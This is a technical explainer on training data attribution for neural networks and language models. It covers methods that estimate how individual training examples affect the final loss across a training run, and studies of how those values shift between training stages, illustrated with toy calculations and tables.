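At the next step, both runs train on the same batch, but from slightly different parameters. Their gradients therefore differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the batch's loss. The difference after the step is

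new δ ≈ δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH) δ

where I is the identity matrix. Every later step contributes another factor of this kind. The dot product of the final difference with the query's gradient then gives the estimated change in the loss:

estimated effect = g(q) · (I − η_last H_last) … (I − η_next H_next) (η/b) g(z)

The query's gradient comes from the final model, while g(z) comes from the model state at the step that used z. A step credit takes both gradients from the same state, with no factors between them.

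The learning rate and the curvature determine how fast an example's effect fades or grows. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the effect by 0.99, so about 37% of it remains after 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, about 99% remains after the same number of steps, and with a curvature of −1, the effect grows to about 2.7 times its original size. An example's effect can therefore last in directions where the later data hardly constrain the model, even if it has vanished in other directions.

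Skipping A would leave θ at 0 instead of 1, so the first difference for A is 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The loss on B has curvature 1, so the next step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.5, leaving −0.5. The validation gradient at θ = 1.5 is also −0.5, so the estimated effect is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. For B, the first difference is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. No steps follow, so the estimate is again 0.25.

The true effect of each copy is 0.375. The estimated change in the parameter is exact, since θ would end at 1 instead of 1.5. The error comes entirely from treating the validation loss as a straight line at the end of training. Adding half the curvature times the squared change in θ (½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125) to the estimate gives 0.375.

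The estimate also reproduces the change of sign for C, the example with x = 1 and y = 1. The estimated effect is 0.047 when training uses C before A and B, 0 when it uses C between them, and −0.188 when it uses C after them. The true effects are 0.055, 0 and −0.156.

#### Working backward from the query

Multiplying out the factors separately for each training example would take far too long. Hara and colleagues start from the query's gradient and work backward. Let u be the gradient of the query's loss at the final model. At each step, from last to first:

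1. Load the parameters, the batch and the learning rate that training used at that step.
2. Give each example in the batch a value of u · (η/b) g(z).
3. Replace u with u − ηHu.

One backward sweep thus gives a value for every training example with respect to one query. The product Hu can be found with only a few gradient computations, without forming the Hessian. If training used an example in several passes through the data, the sum of its values across those passes estimates the effect of removing it from all of them.

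Storage is a larger problem, because the sweep needs the parameters from every step. For GPT-2 small, they take about half a gigabyte per step, or roughly 50 terabytes for a run of 100,000 steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work on large models therefore unrolled only the last pass through the data. This leaves out the effects an example had in earlier passes.

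The approximation error can also build up over many steps. For a non-convex loss, Hara and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang, Song and colleagues later derived a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps, if the learning rate falls suitably and some further assumptions hold. Both are worst-case bounds, so the error in an actual run may be much smaller.

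### One vector for each training example

A backward sweep has to start again for each new query. Wang, Song and colleagues avoid this by separating the part of the formula that doesn't involve the query. They call it the data value embedding of z:

embedding of z = (all the later factors) × (η/b) g(z)

This vector is the estimated change in the final parameters if the step skipped z. Once the embeddings are computed, valuing the whole training set for a new query takes one gradient for the query and one dot product per example.

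To compute the embeddings efficiently, the method replaces each batch's Hessian with the average of g(z′) times its own transpose over the examples z′ in the batch. This is a Gauss-Newton type of approximation. With one example per step, the embedding then satisfies

embedding of z = η g(z) − η × sum, over later examples z′, of (g(z′) · g(z)) × embedding of z′

The calculation starts at the last step, where the embedding is just η g(z), and moves backward. A single running matrix summarizes all the later steps, so the calculation doesn't have to compare every pair of examples.

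The formula shows how later data reduce an early example's effect. If a later example's gradient is similar to the early example's, g(z′) · g(z) is large and positive, so the formula subtracts a large multiple of the later example's embedding. If the two gradients are at right angles, it subtracts nothing directly.

In the test case, B's embedding is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The dot product of the gradients of A and B is 2, so A's embedding is

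0.5 × (−2) − 0.5 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5

Both embeddings are correct, but only because B's squared gradient happens to equal the true curvature, which is 1. If the model already fitted B exactly, B's gradient would be zero and the formula would leave A's effect unchanged, although the true curvature would still halve it. Approximating the curvature by the squared gradient suits language models better, because the curvature of their usual loss shrinks along with the gradient as they become confident in the correct token.

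A data value embedding has one entry for each model parameter, so the method compresses the gradients by random projection and treats each layer separately. Wang, Song and colleagues tested it on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The method processed about 668 examples per second when preparing the stored vectors, compared with 42 for the influence-function method LoGra. Data value embedding saves the gradients during training, whereas LoGra has to recompute every training gradient at the final model. Both methods used about 170 gigabytes of disk space.

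The backward calculation can also run in parallel on separate stretches of training. This gives an example's value for each intermediate checkpoint as well as for the final model, which shows how the value changes during training.

### Treating stretches of training as uniform

SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and assumes that the gradients and Hessians within a segment vary randomly around fixed averages. The segments can be stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, or periods in which the model behaves differently.

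This assumption replaces a long product of different factors with a power of one average factor. Consider a single direction with curvature h, in a segment of K steps with learning rate η. An effect from an earlier segment shrinks by

(1 − ηh)^K ≈ e^(−ηKh)

Training also uses z within the segment. On average over random batches, z contributes (η/n) g(z) per step, where n is the number of examples. Adding up these contributions, each reduced by the steps that follow it, gives

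(1/n) × [(1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h] × g(z)

The influence function has 1/h in place of the expression in square brackets. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the two compare as follows:

| Curvature h | SOURCE multiplier | Influence-function multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | infinite |

Training has had time to converge in high-curvature directions, so the two methods agree there. In flat directions, SOURCE limits the effect to what 1,000 steps could have produced. This resembles damping, but the learning rate and the length of training set its strength, so nobody has to choose it.

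Wang, Nguyen and colleagues explain that for a full network, the powers become matrix exponentials, which SOURCE computes using the EK-FAC approximation to the curvature. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments.

SOURCE can value an example that appeared only in the first stage of training. It computes the example's contribution during that stage, then reduces it by the shrinkage in later stages. An ordinary influence function would assume that the final model is at a minimum of the combined loss for all the stages, which is unlikely if later training made the model worse on the earlier data. SOURCE loses detail mainly within a segment, where it averages over the order of the data. If A and B were in the same segment, it would give them the same value even if their positions mattered.

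### Exact derivatives by replaying the run

MAGIC computes the derivative of the final loss on the query with respect to each example's weight in training, without approximating the curvature or skipping steps. For plain stochastic gradient descent, Hara and colleagues' backward sweep gives the same derivative if it uses the exact Hessians. Ilyas and Engstrom extend the calculation to any optimizer whose update is differentiable. A positive derivative means that more weight on the example would raise the loss, so its sign has to be flipped to match the values here.

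An example's effect can be calculated by going backward through the states of the training run. At each step, automatic differentiation, which normally computes the gradients for training, computes how the final loss depends on the weights of the examples in the batch and on the state before the step. The calculation for the previous step needs only the dependence on that state.

MAGIC avoids storing every state by using REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). If the data order and all other sources of randomness are fixed, training from a saved state always produces the same later states. REPLAY can therefore delete most states and recreate them when needed.

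Suppose a run has 1,000 steps:

1. Train once and save every hundredth state.
2. Replay the last hundred steps from state 900 and save every tenth state.
3. Replay the last ten steps from state 990, save all of them, and differentiate backward through them.
4. Delete those ten states, replay the ten steps from state 980, and continue toward the start in the same way.

The program holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and it runs the equivalent of about four full trainings to produce them. For a run of T steps, splitting each stretch into k parts requires storage proportional to k log_k T and the equivalent of 1 + log_k T training runs. A larger k requires more storage but less replaying. Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY works for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

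MAGIC's derivative is exact, but it only approximates the effect of removing an example. In the test case, MAGIC gives A and B values of 0.25 each, while removing either one actually raises the loss by 0.375. The two values add up to a predicted increase of 0.5 for removing both copies, but the actual increase is 1.875. One example in a large dataset usually matters much less than A does here, so the linear prediction is more accurate, though it gets worse as the share of removed data grows.

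### Why training has to be smooth

A derivative predicts the effect of removing an example only if the final loss changes fairly steadily as the example's weight falls from 1 to 0. Ordinary training often does not meet this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful for improving the training setup.

An invented function shows how an exact derivative can mislead. Suppose the final loss depends on an example's weight w as

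loss = 0.5 + 0.01w + 0.001 sin(1000w)

Raising w from 0 to 1 increases the loss by about 0.01, but the derivative is 0.01 + cos(1000w), which varies between −0.99 and 1.01. Even an exact derivative at a given weight can therefore overstate the change in loss a hundredfold or have the wrong sign.

Engstrom and colleagues looked for better-behaved training routines by measuring what they call metasmoothness. They trained a model three times, with no change to the data, a small change, and twice that change. They then checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction between the first and second models as between the second and third, giving more weight to parameters that moved further. The result is 1 if all the directions agree and −1 if they are all opposite.

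For an image classifier, wider networks were smoother. Scaling down the final layer's output also helped, as did placing batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, before the nonlinear functions instead of after them. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy.

The need for smoothness limits what MAGIC can explain. If a developer has already trained a model with a routine that isn't smooth enough, changing the routine produces a different model, and the derivatives describe the new model, not the original. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest another workaround, training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the attribution from there. This leaves early training unchanged but assigns no value to the data used in those steps.

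### What Adam adds

Most of these formulas assume stochastic gradient descent, where an example's contribution to a step is proportional to its gradient. This proportionality doesn't hold for Adam, because removing an example changes both of the optimizer's running averages, including the one that sets the step's divisor.

The formula for stochastic gradient descent can mispredict an example's effect on the first step of an Adam run. Adam corrects for starting its two running averages at zero, so the first update to a parameter has a size equal to the learning rate, and its direction depends only on the sign of the batch gradient. Suppose a batch contains A and B, each with a gradient of −2, so the average is −2. Skipping A while keeping the same divisor gives an average of −1. The formula predicts that this halves the update, but Adam takes exactly the same step. Skipping A still affects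 later steps because it changes the two running averages.

The problem also affects step credits. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores that assume stochastic gradient descent and the examples' actual contributions under Adam. Their version treats the optimizer's state as fixed when it compares subsets of a batch, so the examples' contributions add up again. Training with it runs at about 95% of normal speed.

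An example's effect on the rest of the run also depends on how it changes the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients and their squares. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Its method, AdamW-influence, tracks three differences between the run that skips z and the actual run: δ in the parameters, μ in the average of gradients, and ν in the average of squared gradients.

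When step t skips z, the batch gradient changes by −g(z)/b, which changes both averages and then the parameters. At each later step, the gradient changes by about Hδ, and the differences become

new μ = β₁μ + (1 − β₁) Hδ

new ν = β₂ν + 2(1 − β₂) G × Hδ

new δ = (1 − ηλ) δ − η × (change in Adam's ratio due to the new μ and ν)

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from the two averages, G is the batch gradient, and λ sets how much AdamW shrinks the parameters. The multiplication by G is separate for each parameter, and the factor of 2 comes from differentiating the square. Even if δ is zero at some point, as it is after the first step above, μ and ν can make it nonzero again.

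Like data value embedding, AdamW-influence works backward with a running matrix and produces one vector per training example. The matrix covers three sets of differences instead of one, so it takes about three times as much memory and computation. AdamW-influence's values matched measured trajectory-specific effects better than the SGD version's did in all four tested combinations of model and dataset.

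AdamW-influence also needs an alternative to random projection for compression, because random projection mixes the parameters together, while Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a value specific to that parameter. Deng and colleagues keep only a random selection of parameters. For language models this selection has to be very small, so they average the scores from ten selections.

*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in large language models, can avoid the selection by running the same recurrence from the query's gradient, so it doesn't need the large running matrix. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of queries, as it does in Hara and colleagues' original sweep.

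### Many queries at once

MAGIC needs a separate replay for each query, and each replay takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC needed less compute than TRAK or EK-FAC, which took 20 to 100 times as much as training one model. But those methods need little more compute for additional queries, while 500 queries would take MAGIC as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

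One replay is still enough if only the average loss on the 500 queries matters. The backward calculation is linear, so starting it from the average of the query gradients gives the average of the scores. More replays are needed only when each query must have its own scores.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use this linearity to estimate the separate scores from fewer replays. The scores form a table with one row per query and one column per training example, and a replay can compute any weighted combination of the rows. If many rows are similar, a few well-chosen combinations contain most of the information in the table.

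Suppose two queries have the rows of scores (3, 1) and (6, 2). One replay of their sum gives (9, 3). Both rows are multiples of (9, 3), so only the size of each multiple is unknown. If the rows are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) and the best estimate of each row along that direction is (0.5, 0.5), so the estimates don't distinguish the two queries.

Finding the right multiples requires the dot product of each unknown row with the measured combination. One additional pass forward through training provides all of these dot products. This pass computes how the final parameters would respond if the example weights changed slightly in proportion to the measured scores. The dot product of that response with each query's gradient is the value needed for that query's row.

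The best combinations depend on the purpose. The MAGE procedure is designed to minimize the total squared error in recovering the whole table, so queries with large scores count most. SPELL rescales the queries so that they count about equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Chen and colleagues tested both procedures with 500 queries, on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters. With 100 replays on the image classifier, MAGE recovered about 97% of the table's total squared size but had an LDS of 0.34, because a minority of queries accounted for most of that total. SPELL recovered much less of the total but had an LDS of 0.45.

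The LDS after removing 1% of the training data shows what the savings cost in accuracy:

| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other practical ways of using the same number of replays, including measuring 100 queries individually and estimating the rest from them. But it still lost around half of MAGIC's accuracy with a fifth of the replays. Sketching is therefore most useful when exact scores for every query would take too much compute.

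### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in the question they answer as well as in their cost:

| Method | Question answered | Model states used | Cost | Optimizer assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn with checkpoints | How much would the example lower the loss if training used it at these checkpoints? | A few saved checkpoints | One gradient per example and query at each checkpoint | SGD |
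| In-Run Data Shapley | What share of the fall in loss at each step belongs to the example? | Every state, during training | About the same as training for first order, twice as much for second order | SGD, with a separate version for Adam |
| SGD-influence | How would the final loss change if training skipped the example? | Every state, from storage | One backward sweep per query | SGD |
| Data value embedding | The same, for any later query | Compressed gradients from every step | One backward calculation, then one dot product per example and query | SGD |
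| SOURCE | How would the final loss change on average if the example had less weight in a segment? | A few checkpoints per run | Gradients and approximate curvature at each checkpoint | SGD, with an extension to optimizers such as Adam |
| MAGIC with REPLAY | How fast does this run's final loss change with the example's weight? | Every state, through replay | About 3 to 5 trainings per query | Any differentiable optimizer, with smooth training |
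| AdamW-influence | How would the final loss change if an AdamW run skipped the example? | Compressed gradients and optimizer memory from every step | About three times the backward calculation of data value embedding | AdamW |
| Sketched metadifferentiation | The same as MAGIC, approximately, for many queries | Every state, through replay | One replay and one forward pass per combination of queries | Same as MAGIC |

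## How do data values change in real training runs?

Researchers have tracked data values during the training of several networks, from a toy model with eight training examples to a language model with 410 million parameters. The values changed a great deal in all of them, and some examples went from helpful to harmful. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* gives the most detailed account, including a theory of when values should change and several retraining tests.

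### Influence from nearby models

An ordinary influence function is hard to use in the middle of training, because it assumes that the model has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* instead uses the Bayesian influence function, in a form that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* developed for single checkpoints. This method looks at many slightly different versions of a model and asks whether the versions that do better on a training example also do better on the query:

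1. Start at a checkpoint and take a long series of small training steps, adding random noise to each step and pulling the parameters gently back toward the checkpoint.
2. Along the way, record the loss on the training example and the loss on the query.
3. Compute the covariance of the two lists of losses, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together.

With the sign chosen so that a positive value is helpful,

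value of z = covariance of (loss on z) and (loss on q)

The noisy steps draw parameters from a probability distribution called a local posterior. The probability of a parameter setting is proportional to

exp(−total training loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the checkpoint)

Giving z a little more weight makes settings with a high loss on z less likely. The average loss on the query then falls at a rate equal to the covariance, which is a standard result from statistical physics.

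The one-parameter model from earlier sections shows how the sign can change. Its prediction is θ times x, the query has x = 1 and y = 2, and example C has x = 1 and y = 1. Suppose there are three equally likely versions of the model around each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Nearby values of θ | Losses on C | Losses on the query | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | −0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.50, 0.28 | 2.53, 2.00, 1.53 | +0.084 |
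| θ = 1.5 | 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 | 0.03, 0.13, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.13, 0.03 | −0.010 |

At θ = 0, the versions that do better on C also do better on the query, but at θ = 1.5 they do worse on it.

For a model with a single well-defined minimum and plenty of data, the covariance is close to the ordinary influence function, and γ acts as damping. The covariance and the influence function can differ when gradients vanish. At θ = 2, the model fits example A (x = 1, y = 2) perfectly, so its gradient is zero and the influence function assigns it zero value. The covariance is still slightly positive, because any move away from θ = 2 raises the loss on both A and the query.

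The method works at any checkpoint and gives separate values for individual tokens without extra computation. For an example that training has not yet used, the covariance estimates the effect of introducing it with a small weight. The method's main weakness is that it is difficult to draw representative samples from a deep network's posterior. Nobody has a rigorous way to choose γ or the "temperature", which sets how tightly the training data constrain the samples. Because these settings are part of the definition, changing them changes the quantity being estimated. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* list the choice of these settings among the method's limitations, along with a current scale of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

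### Why values should peak and change sign

The theory behind the stages is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose best parameters do not form a single isolated point. It predicts that the posterior can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one as the number of training examples, n, grows. For each solution, one calculates approximately

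n × average loss + λ × log n

where λ measures complexity, and the posterior favors the solution with the lower total. For example, suppose the complex solution has an average loss 0.1 lower and a λ higher by 5. With 100 examples, the better fit is worth 10 but the extra complexity costs 23, so the simple solution wins. With 1,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the complexity costs only 35.

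During the switch, the posterior is split between the two solutions. If a share p of it has reached the new one, the covariance is

average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) × (change in loss on z) × (change in loss on q)

where both changes are from the old solution to the new one. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.2, and the switch lowers the loss on z by 2 but raises the loss on q by 1:

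| Share in the new solution | Within solutions | Between solutions | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 99% | 0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

The second term is largest when the posterior is evenly split between the old and new solutions, so values can peak or briefly change sign in the middle of a transition. The peak should be highest for examples on which the two solutions differ most. A lasting change of sign requires the covariance within the new solution to differ from the covariance within the old one.

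### The dog and the sparrow

The first test used a small two-layer linear network. It learned which of 15 features belong to each of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. It separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving the dog more weight helped it learn about the sparrow and hurt its learning about the pine. Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight hurt its learning about the sparrow. The dog's effects on the cat and the penguin were similar at first and diverged later. Giving the dog more weight raised another animal's loss the most around the time the network's internal representations of the dog and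 that animal diverged.

To check these values, the researchers retrained the network without one object and compared the losses on the others throughout training. The leave-one-out curves had a similar shape to the Bayesian ones. Part of this agreement arises because the published curves use the sampling settings that correlated best with the leave-one-out results. But damped influence functions at the intermediate checkpoints also changed similarly over time, as did values from a formula derived directly from the network's training dynamics.

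In a second check, they removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time, starting at many different points. Removing it around epoch 3,000 raised the cat's loss the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered the loss the most. These times matched the two extremes of the Bayesian curve. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected if the network learns the broader distinction first.

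The researchers summed the difference in loss over the 100 epochs of each removal, so this experiment is closer to a test of step credit than of the effect on the final model. The network eventually fits all eight objects, so a brief removal should have little effect by the end of training.

The toy results are good evidence that values change sign between stages, but not that the switch described by the Bayesian theory is the cause. In the theory, the posterior changes because the number of examples, n, grows, but this network trained on the same eight objects in every epoch. Its stages arise because gradient descent from very small weights learns the strongest patterns in the data first. The formula that reproduces the changes of sign describes this process and does not need a posterior. The sampling also worked best with a strong pull toward the checkpoint, so the samples are less likely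 to have covered two separate solutions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* acknowledges that the link between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent is its main theoretical gap.

### Brackets and repeated patterns

The next experiments used the public checkpoints of the Pythia language models, including one with 14 million parameters. The researchers sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words and line breaks, then averaged the values for each pair of classes. They used correlations instead of covariances because correlations were more stable. A correlation measures how consistently two losses move together, regardless of how far they move.

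On average, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, then became increasingly harmful to each other as the model learned to tell them apart. But matching pairs of curly, square and angle brackets came to help each other as training went on, while parentheses did not.

Another class was induction patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, a model that has learned induction predicts "Potter", using components called induction heads. The value of induction tokens for one another began to change at around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier work on the Pythia models had found that the induction mechanism itself strengthens and weakens at similar times.

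The researchers trained their own 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps, because the public checkpoints are far apart at the critical stage. They measured values on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first, so that repetition was the only useful pattern. The values between repeated tokens rose sharply and then leveled off, while the values between other tokens stayed low. A direct measure of the induction heads started to rise slightly before the values did, so in this run the values did not give advance warning of the transition.

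The researchers then tested whether timing has a causal effect. They trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Different runs used different windows but had the same initial parameters and data order:

- In the earliest windows, when the measured values suggested interference between induction tokens, the extra weight delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming.
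- From step 2,000 to 2,500, it made little difference to when they formed, although they stayed strong for longer after their peak.
- From step 4,000 to 4,500 and from 5,000 to 5,500, it made them form quickly, as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the run without extra weight.

This is the study's strongest evidence because the same change to the same kind of data had opposite effects at different times. However, the comparison used only one initialization and data order, and it measured the strength of the induction heads, not the model's loss. Quadrupling the weight is also a much larger change than the tiny one an influence function describes.

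### Early, middle and late batches

Data value embedding follows each example's effect through the later updates. Wang, Song and colleagues used it to estimate how much each batch lowered the final validation loss of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile. Batches from a period at the start lasting less than 4% of the run had very high values. Values then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually until the end.

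Their explanation combines the size of an example's gradient with how much of its effect survives later training. With invented numbers:

| When training uses the example | Size of gradient | Share of effect that survives | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| End | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Gradients are large at the start of training and then shrink quickly. In this method, smaller later gradients also erase less of an earlier example's effect, so the first examples lose much of their influence but still end up with more than later ones. Examples from the middle of training have gradients about as large as later ones, but more training follows them, and later examples that teach similar things make them redundant.

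There are two reasons to be careful with the three phases. First, the run used AdamW, but the scores assume plain stochastic gradient descent, a mismatch that Wang, Song and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for the early peak, because AdamW divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, and the run also scaled down any gradient above a fixed size. Large early gradients may therefore have moved the model much less than the scores indicate.

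The second reason is that the published curve divides each batch's score by the learning rate, which rose from near zero over the first 2,000 steps and later fell. If a batch from step 200 and a batch from step 2,000 have the same height on the curve, the earlier batch has only about a tenth of the estimated effect on the final model. Without this division, the early peak and the rise at the end would both be lower.

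The same three phases appeared when the researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch on two datasets. When they continued training an already trained GPT-2, the late rise did not appear on the Pile but did appear on a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles, probably because the model overfit during three passes through so little text.

A GPT-2 run on those articles shows this effect on a single text. The query was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. After the second and third passes, that training text had the highest value, as expected, but after the first pass, a text about the history of war ranked higher. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to the training text's position in the middle phase of the first pass, where values are low.

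### Which kinds of text help at which stage

In-Run Data Shapley gives each example credit for the fall in loss at the training step that uses it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used it to see which of the Pile's domains helped GPT-2 predict a mathematical text during the first 10,000 steps. Scientific papers from arXiv had by far the largest share of the total value, much larger than their share of the data. General web pages helped at first, but their value soon became negative and then approached zero.

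Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that general text teaches a new model basic grammar and common knowledge, which it needs for any subject, and that specialized text matters more later. This is plausible and resembles the pattern in the toy network, which learned broad distinctions first, but they did not test it by removing web pages at different stages. The query was a single corpus of mathematical text. The training setup allowed up to 500,000 steps, and "later" means within the first 2% of those. The run used AdamW, but the scores assume plain gradient descent. Such scores matched actual contributions poorly in tests by Ding and colleagues, so the reversal for web pages needs to be checked with the version of the scores made for Adam.

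Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, avoid this problem by using MAGIC, which differentiates through the actual optimizer. They trained a 152-million-parameter model on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats:

- worked examples, which show each step in the format of the test
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words
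- code traces, which write them as lines of a program

The test had 200 problems that required adding first and then multiplying. The training data included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The researchers trained each of four checkpoints for another 100 steps on new data and scored every block of 512 tokens by its effect on the test loss at the end of those steps. Retraining confirmed that the scores were accurate for all four checkpoints.

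The table shows each format's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, divided by its share of all blocks, followed by the same ratio for the most harmful 5%. A ratio of 1 is what chance would give:

| | Before the skill | Skill appearing | Skill forming | Skill present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at the start | 0 | 17 | 89 | 174 |
| Worked examples | 2.83 / 2.63 | 2.64 / 2.43 | 2.10 / 1.92 | 1.44 / 1.21 |
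| Primitive facts | 2.13 / 2.15 | 2.14 / 2.16 | 2.40 / 2.48 | 1.63 / 1.61 |
| Verbal procedures | 0.96 / 1.07 | 1.21 / 1.23 | 1.15 / 1.16 | 0.89 / 0.82 |
| Code traces | 1.20 / 1.21 | 1.39 / 1.41 | 1.51 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| Web text | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.83 |

Worked examples were the most influential format before the model could solve any problems, but primitive facts overtook them while the skill was forming. Once the model had the skill, the formats differed much less in influence. In every window, the formats with the most helpful blocks also had the most harmful ones, so the table shows which formats moved the test loss most in either direction. Worked examples may have been influential partly because they were the only format that matched the test.

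The size of the effects also changed. Removing a random 1% of the blocks typically changed the test loss by 0.00027 in the first window and by 0.000006 in the last, which is 44 times smaller. But the loss itself fell by a factor of about 600, so the typical change grew from 0.08% of the remaining loss to about 1.1%. Whether the data became less valuable depends on whether value is measured by the absolute or relative change in loss.

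### The size of the dataset

An example's value also depends on how much other data the model has. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much each of 1,000 film reviews improved a logistic regression when they added it to random training sets of 100 to 1,000 reviews. For each size, they averaged the improvement over 1,000 training sets. The average contribution of an example z to a dataset of size k closely followed

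c(z) ÷ k^α(z)

where c(z) sets the overall size of the contribution and α(z) how quickly it shrinks. Both differ from one example to another. The formula explained 98.7% of the variation in the averages across reviews and dataset sizes. It also fitted well for two other datasets and for small neural networks and support vector machines, explaining at least 92.9% of the variation in each case.

Most of the exponents were between 1 and 1.5, which is enough of a difference to change the ranking. Take two invented examples, P with c = 10 and α = 1.5, and Q with c = 1 and α = 1:

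| Size of the other data | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| Average over all sizes from 10 to 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0047 |

P has the higher average, but Q is worth three times as much to someone who already has 1,000 examples. Data Shapley averages over dataset sizes in a similar way, so it can favor examples that help mainly when data are scarce.

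The formula allows two examples to swap ranks, but an example's average contribution always keeps the same sign, because c(z) alone determines the sign. Covert and colleagues often found that a single example helped when added to some datasets and hurt when added to others of the same size. Their experiments trained a new model for every dataset, so they measured the effect of having more data rather than of being further along in one training run.

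### Why the curves disagree

These studies seem to disagree about whether late data matter more or less than early data:

| Study | What the score measures | Change over time or with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Song and colleagues | Effect on the final model, divided by the learning rate | High, then low, then rising |
| Wang, Mittal and colleagues | Fall in loss at the example's own step | Shrinks toward zero |
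| Lee and colleagues | Effect on the loss at the end of a 100-step window | Shrinks, but grows relative to the remaining loss |
| Covert and colleagues | Effect of adding an example to a larger dataset | Shrinks at a rate that depends on the example |

Most of the disagreement comes from using different measures. An example seen late in training usually lowers the loss by less at its own step, because there is less left to learn, but less training follows to make it redundant. The identical examples A and B, for instance, had very different step credits, although removing either one raised the final loss by the same amount. Step credits can therefore fall during training while effects on the final model stay flat or even rise.

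The studies agree more about which kind of data matters. In the toy network and in GPT-2, examples from a broad category helped early and then became less useful or harmful. The arithmetic model fits this pattern less closely, since web text had little influence on the test problems at any point before the model had largely learned to solve them. This may be because the first window came after 1,510 training steps, when the model already had some basic knowledge of language.

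### Opposite effects in one total

Methods such as TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley usually add up an example's values over the whole run. If an example helps at one stage and harms at another, its positive and negative values can cancel, leaving a total similar to that of an example that never had an effect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* raises this possibility for all methods that sum over training.

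A total can even have the wrong sign for a decision about removal. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and trains on C, A, B and then C again:

| | First use of C | Second use of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss at that step | +0.875 | −0.166 | +0.709 |
| Fall in final loss due to that use | +0.045 | −0.166 | −0.121 |

The total step credit makes C look very useful, but removing both uses would lower the final loss by 0.111. The sum in the second row has the right sign and nearly the right size, so it is a good guide for a developer who must keep or drop both uses. It does not show that the best choice is to keep the first use and drop the second. Methods that compute a value for each step produce this information and lose it only when they add the values up.

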